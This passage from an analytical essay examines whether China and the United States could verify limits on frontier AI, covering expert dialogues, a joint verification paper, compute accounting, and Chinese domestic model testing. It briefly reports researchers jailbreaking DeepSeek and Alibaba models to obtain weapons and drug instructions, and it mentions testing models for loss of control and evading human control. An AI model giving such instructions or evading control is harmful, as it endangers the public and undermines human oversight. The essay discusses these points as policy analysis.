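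Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and AsiaOne describes no scheme for verifying them. Jiang did call for a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. An agreed definition would at least give a future inspector something to check. The hotline might also go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident. She attributes such silence to officials' need to wait for a decision from top leaders.

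### The statements from Venice and Shanghai

Some leading Chinese scientists have gone much further than the security scholars. In September 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Venice to discuss how to enforce red lines on AI development, as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua, among the participants. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

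IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments to require independent audits before developers release their models. Auditors would get enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. The audits would be domestic, but the statement also calls for an international body to set verification standards, which states might enforce by making market access depend on compliance.

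The participants saw verification between states as a later step. They wanted research into privacy-preserving methods that might one day let a government check another's safety claims, including its "declarations of significant training runs". Comprehensive verification could eventually combine independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In Gardels's published version, the target for the research funds is one third of spending on AI research and development, while in the archived statement it is "a significant fraction".

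Ten months after the group mentioned chip mechanisms, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. The contrast suggests that some prominent Chinese experts distinguish between monitoring that both sides design and monitoring that one side imposes. However, the group did not ask China or any other state to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. When the dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that others could verify, and for a body in which national safety authorities would agree on how to verify them.

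A larger group made similar proposals in a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the November 2025 report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They proposed shared testing platforms under the United Nations and emergency procedures for halting the release of dangerous models. AI Safety in China says the report could influence the regulator, but notes that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

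### The joint paper of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the Venice meeting, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on verification between the two countries. Its twelve authors include Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying (a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai), Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong, as well as Ó hÉigeartaigh. The forum lists them without their institutions, and none of them represents a government.

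The paper uses lessons from past cooperation to explore what China and the United States could and could not verify together. This makes it more guarded than Dong's appeal to the Cold War. Shih and colleagues then ask how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "No training run in this data centre exceeded 10^27 operations last year" can be checked because it specifies a place, a quantity and a period, whereas "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague.

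They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of verifying such claims, and present the three as complementary. Judging by its name, oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, such as auditors who examine a developer's records and question its staff. It can cover matters that nobody has quantified, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures. But the state has to let the auditors see a good deal of confidential material and trust them to keep it secret.

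Proof-based verification presumably covers methods like the cryptographic ones Dong describes. A state would reveal the claim and some fingerprints but could keep the weights and data secret. Infrastructure-based verification probably takes its evidence from chips, networks and data centres. It would require a state to disclose something about how much computing capacity it has and how it uses it, which would also interest military planners. On this reading, the three kinds of verification resemble the audits, software records and chip mechanisms in the Venice statement.

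Combining the methods makes sense because each can catch problems the others miss. An auditor may miss a false record that a cryptographic check would expose. But the auditor could judge whether the developer chose a sensible safety test, which a valid cryptographic proof does not show. An inventory of computing equipment might reveal a second set of chips that both other methods missed.

Shih and colleagues also consider how to conduct verification research that both countries would trust. Dong and the Venice participants want joint work too, so Chinese supporters of verification agree most clearly on this point. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the risks of working with a rival and finds verification research particularly well suited to cooperation.

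The paper is not a draft agreement. It stresses that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. It shows that the Chinese authors consider all three approaches worth discussing, including checks on infrastructure, but not that they would advise Beijing to accept any particular one. Lu's emphasis was different in the earlier *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025), which recommended crisis management in security matters and joint research on AI risks. That is closer to Sun's position.

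### Can cryptography replace access?

If a proof can hide weights and data, it may seem that China could satisfy a verifier without letting anyone in. This is true only of the computing that the proof covers. Under a compute ceiling, what matters is the total:

*compute available = compute at declared sites + compute at undeclared sites*

Cryptography can help check what happened at declared sites, but not at undeclared ones. In the earlier example, the forbidden training run needed roughly 700 million chip-hours. A state could prove that all its declared data centres stayed within the rules while owning 50,000 undeclared chips of the same kind. Those chips could complete the run in about 14,000 hours, or 19 months, and the proofs would still be valid.

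*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised data centres as a separate violation from unauthorised training. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Mark Daley considers an agreement that would require the two countries to declare large training runs on "covered chips", which leaves chips outside the agreement unaddressed. He thinks such a deal could suit both sides if neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect that would have a strong motive to build a hidden site.

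Even at a declared site, someone has to confirm that the records behind a proof come from the chips in the building, and that those chips did nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that would put special verification hardware in data centres and process the evidence in a separate facility that both sides had checked. Technicians would have to install the hardware, and inspectors would probably have to return to make sure that nobody had bypassed it.

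Cryptography could still make inspection much easier to accept by letting inspectors count chips and examine seals without seeing the training data or the model. But the hardware could provoke the same suspicion as the H20 chip. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that an American rule requiring certain exported chips to pass through the United States for testing had heightened Chinese fears of tampering and back doors.

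The search for undeclared sites has to rely on other evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Records of chip production and sales would also help, but American companies can no longer supply all of these records. According to Fudan University, Chinese-made AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025. To count these chips, a verifier would need figures from Chinese manufacturers and a way to check them, which might mean visiting chip factories as well as data centres.

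## How do Concordia AI and Matt Sheehan interpret China's position?

Concordia AI, a research organisation in Beijing, and Matt Sheehan, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, both think China and the United States could work together on AI safety. Neither speaks for a government. Most of their evidence concerns what China does at home, so it bears only indirectly on whether China would let foreigners check its compliance with an AI limit.

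### An observer that also takes part

Ng's talk *AI Policy in China* is based on *State of AI Safety in China*, a report by her employer, Concordia AI, which she describes as a social enterprise. For the report, Concordia AI's staff review Chinese policy, technical research, industry practice, expert and public opinion, and China's positions abroad. They sort policy measures by how binding they are, from mandatory regulations to voluntary standards.

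Concordia AI also does its own safety work. It wrote a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. It also tests frontier models and hosts a safety forum at China's main AI conference. These ties probably give it both access that a foreign analyst would lack and reasons not to offend the people it writes about.

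Concordia AI's clearest finding is that Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month and 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Catherine Thorbecke, in a column carried by Jewish World Review, writes that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as AI agents spread.

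On international governance, the 2024 edition cited China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement on AI risks), a joint statement with France and plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. None of these involved inspection. The findings that EconoTimes reports from the 2026 edition do not cover verification either. Counts of safety papers could not show whether China would accept inspection, since a laboratory can publish a great deal on safety without letting a foreign government inspect it.

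### Expert reactions in May 2026

After President Trump's visit to Beijing, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected Chinese experts' published comments on the new AI dialogue. The comments are a selection, so they cannot show how common each view is. Among them, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua favor narrow, practical steps, which is consistent with their other writing. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective AI governance.

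None of the summarised comments mentions verification or inspection. The closest is from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports mutual exchanges on safety incidents and model-testing methods but says China would not accept being drawn into review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". That rules out an American inspectorate but not a jointly written scheme, though Cai does not say China would accept one. Exchanging testing methods also requires much less access than exchanging models to test.

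The likely agenda may partly explain the silence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and two governments can cooperate against terrorists and criminals without inspecting each other.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now because the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as critical to their rivalry. He therefore expects the most important decisions to be domestic. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does.

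Exchanges between the two countries would improve those domestic efforts. Sheehan wants experts and officials to share some of what they know about emerging threats and about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Such talks are delicate, because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. He would weigh how much safer each technique makes a model against how much more capable it makes it. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

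The talks would also show each side what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders in both capitals will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race. In his view, the Americans cannot take Chinese officials' word for it when they say they take a risk "very seriously", but detailed discussion often reveals whether officials have thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Such discussion can make each side more confident that the other understands the risk, but not that its intentions are good.

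This is some evidence, but it falls well short of verification. Officials may fully understand a danger and still decide to accept it, or may not know what a company in their own country is doing. Sheehan concedes that understanding does not guarantee action, and would combine evidence of understanding with an analysis of the other side's interests.

Sheehan's last condition is that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He thinks that safety work done as a grudging concession will fail, and that American officials should walk away if a bargain is all China wants. Keeping safety separate from trade may be hard, since the first session of the dialogue took place within trade consultations. Salib (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves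 it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Sheehan's objection is persuasive for open-ended research, which people do badly when they see no point in it. It is weaker for a limit on training compute, because a verifier can count chip-hours whatever the owner's motives.

### What Sheehan makes of the *Qiushi* essay

Sheehan's approach depends on China having its own reasons to fear advanced AI. In September 2026, he was cautious about how far China's leaders had moved toward such fears. He said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He argued that Americans fit each new development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), while China's political leaders had not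 been drawn to that view.

The *Qiushi* essay on AI and human survival appeared two months later. When Sheehan remarked on the strength of its language, he was commenting on the words and where they appeared, not on a change of policy. jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. It still fits Sheehan's argument, because a leadership that fears losing control has a reason to test its own models even if the United States does nothing. Such a leadership might also want to know what American laboratories are doing, which would give it some interest in verification, though Sheehan does not draw that inference.

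### Can parallel action slow a race?

Parallel action needs no inspectors, and either country can begin at once, but neither has any assurance that its rival won't race ahead. This hardly matters for measures that have domestic benefits. A government gains from knowing whether its companies' models can help someone make a pathogen, even if its rival never runs the same test. Assurance matters more for slowing the development of frontier models, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind.

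Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. A simple example shows how much confidence that might take. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if both countries hold back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Let *p* be the probability that its rival holds back, and let *L* be the value of racing ahead while the rival holds back:

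value of holding back = 10*p*

value of racing = *L* × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*)

If *L* is 12, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If *L* is only 9, holding back is better once *p* exceeds 0.8. Verification can help in both cases because it raises *p* when the rival is honest and lowers *L* by exposing a cheating rival before its lead grows large.

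Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts that the first country to reach some threshold of superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", such as the ability to disable its rival's nuclear forces. He notes that nuclear security specialists find that idea hard to accept. If he is right, *L* is smaller than many in Washington fear, and a slowdown could hold without perfect verification. Otherwise, even a small chance of undetected cheating might be too much.

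The engineering firm Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. Amodo thinks such pacing requires verification, and suggests that outsiders might check, for example, whether certain chips are running finished models or training new ones. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but others without products to sell agree. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification central because its parties would not trust one another.

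NIPP (2026), a commentary from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and predicts that Beijing would sign AI rules and make sure its own developers ignored them, while American law forced American companies to comply. It argues that China would welcome a slowdown because it is behind. The prediction is most plausible for rules that nobody can check. It does not explain why China has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections, although those involved less valuable secrets.

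It is also unclear whether anyone in power wants a slowdown. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. These statements support Sheehan's judgement that a binding agreement is out of reach for now, and suggest that Chinese dislike of inspectors is not the only obstacle.

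Sheehan accepts that parallel action "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. That would be difficult if nobody had prepared the equipment for verification, so Dong Ting's argument for working on verification before trust exists fits Sheehan's plan. Joint research on verification commits neither government to a limit, and could be one of the exchanges he recommends.

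### Does safety work show openness to inspection?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, makes the fiercest criticism of optimistic readings. In late 2025, he warned foreigners against being mesmerised by China's regulations and promises, which he said "well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI amplify. He and his colleagues had used a simple, years-old trick, which OpenAI had long since blocked, to get instructions for making anthrax, explosives and fentanyl from models by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to DeepSeek's own figures, users could defeat its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models.

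Colville's tests are good evidence that heavy regulation had not made those models safe. They do less to discredit Concordia AI, which also publishes unwelcome results. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that tests in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. In any case, a country's willingness to admit inspectors may not depend on how careful its developers are.

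To explain China's motives, Sheehan cites an expert commentary, published with a Chinese AI safety framework, which states that the framework should win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. If reputation is the aim, China may favour visible commitments that require little of it over inspections, which would require more. But wanting trust can also lead a government to accept checks, as it did when China's Foreign Ministry argued for joining the nuclear test ban.

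Interpretation is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, argues that China's main debate is over how to spread AI quickly without weakening the Party's control of information. The people most worried about frontier risks have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. AI Safety in China offers some support for this view, reporting that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

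Public debate is a poor guide to what officials would accept, because Chinese researchers do not work under the same conditions as Western campaigners. Colville doubts that scientists who sincerely want international cooperation can push against government priorities. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and that the rules favour established institutions. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Some criticism does appear, and Xiao Qian has faulted Beijing for lacking a clear agenda. Still, the absence of public calls for foreign inspection does not show that no Chinese expert supports it. Support for inspection in an official journal would be better evidence of what officials would accept, since the journal's editors would have had to think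 it permissible.

### From domestic tests to outside checks

China's domestic rules could nevertheless help outside verifiers. Sheehan describes a system in which models must be registered and tested, and experts from industry, universities and government write technical standards together. Chemical inspectors start with the facilities a state has declared, and AI inspectors could likewise start with a national register of models and their test results.

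Chinese institutions are adding to this system. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that a think tank under the industry ministry invited companies to submit models for assessment in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a new AI safety group within TC260, a national standards committee. At the group's first meeting in March, its chair, Zhou Bowen, suggested exploring mutual international recognition of test results. Zhou also directs Shanghai AI Lab and has influence over Chinese standards, but his suggestion is not government policy.

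The two countries would first need to agree on a set of tests, separate from China's existing ones, for the dangers they both want to limit. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese government's new benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and invented answers. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from Human Rights in China, cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered Chinese technical standards for generative AI. An American verifier would learn nothing about a model's biological weapons risk from a certificate that it avoids forbidden political topics.

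Outsiders would also need to see the results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. If so, disclosing those results confidentially to a verifier would be a smaller step than starting to test, but somebody in Beijing would still have to authorise it.

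Someone would then have to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed testing. Amodo lists this among the claims that verification equipment could establish without revealing the weights. Even then, a register of models would not record chips, and it would miss any model that a developer kept private. Domestic testing is therefore a better starting point for verifying a ban on releasing dangerous models than a ceiling on training compute.

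It is unclear who would run such a scheme. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that support from national leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. The United States would need such agencies too. If China opened its register and test results to foreign checks, it would presumably expect American companies to submit comparable evidence, since Cai's first condition for cooperation was reciprocity.
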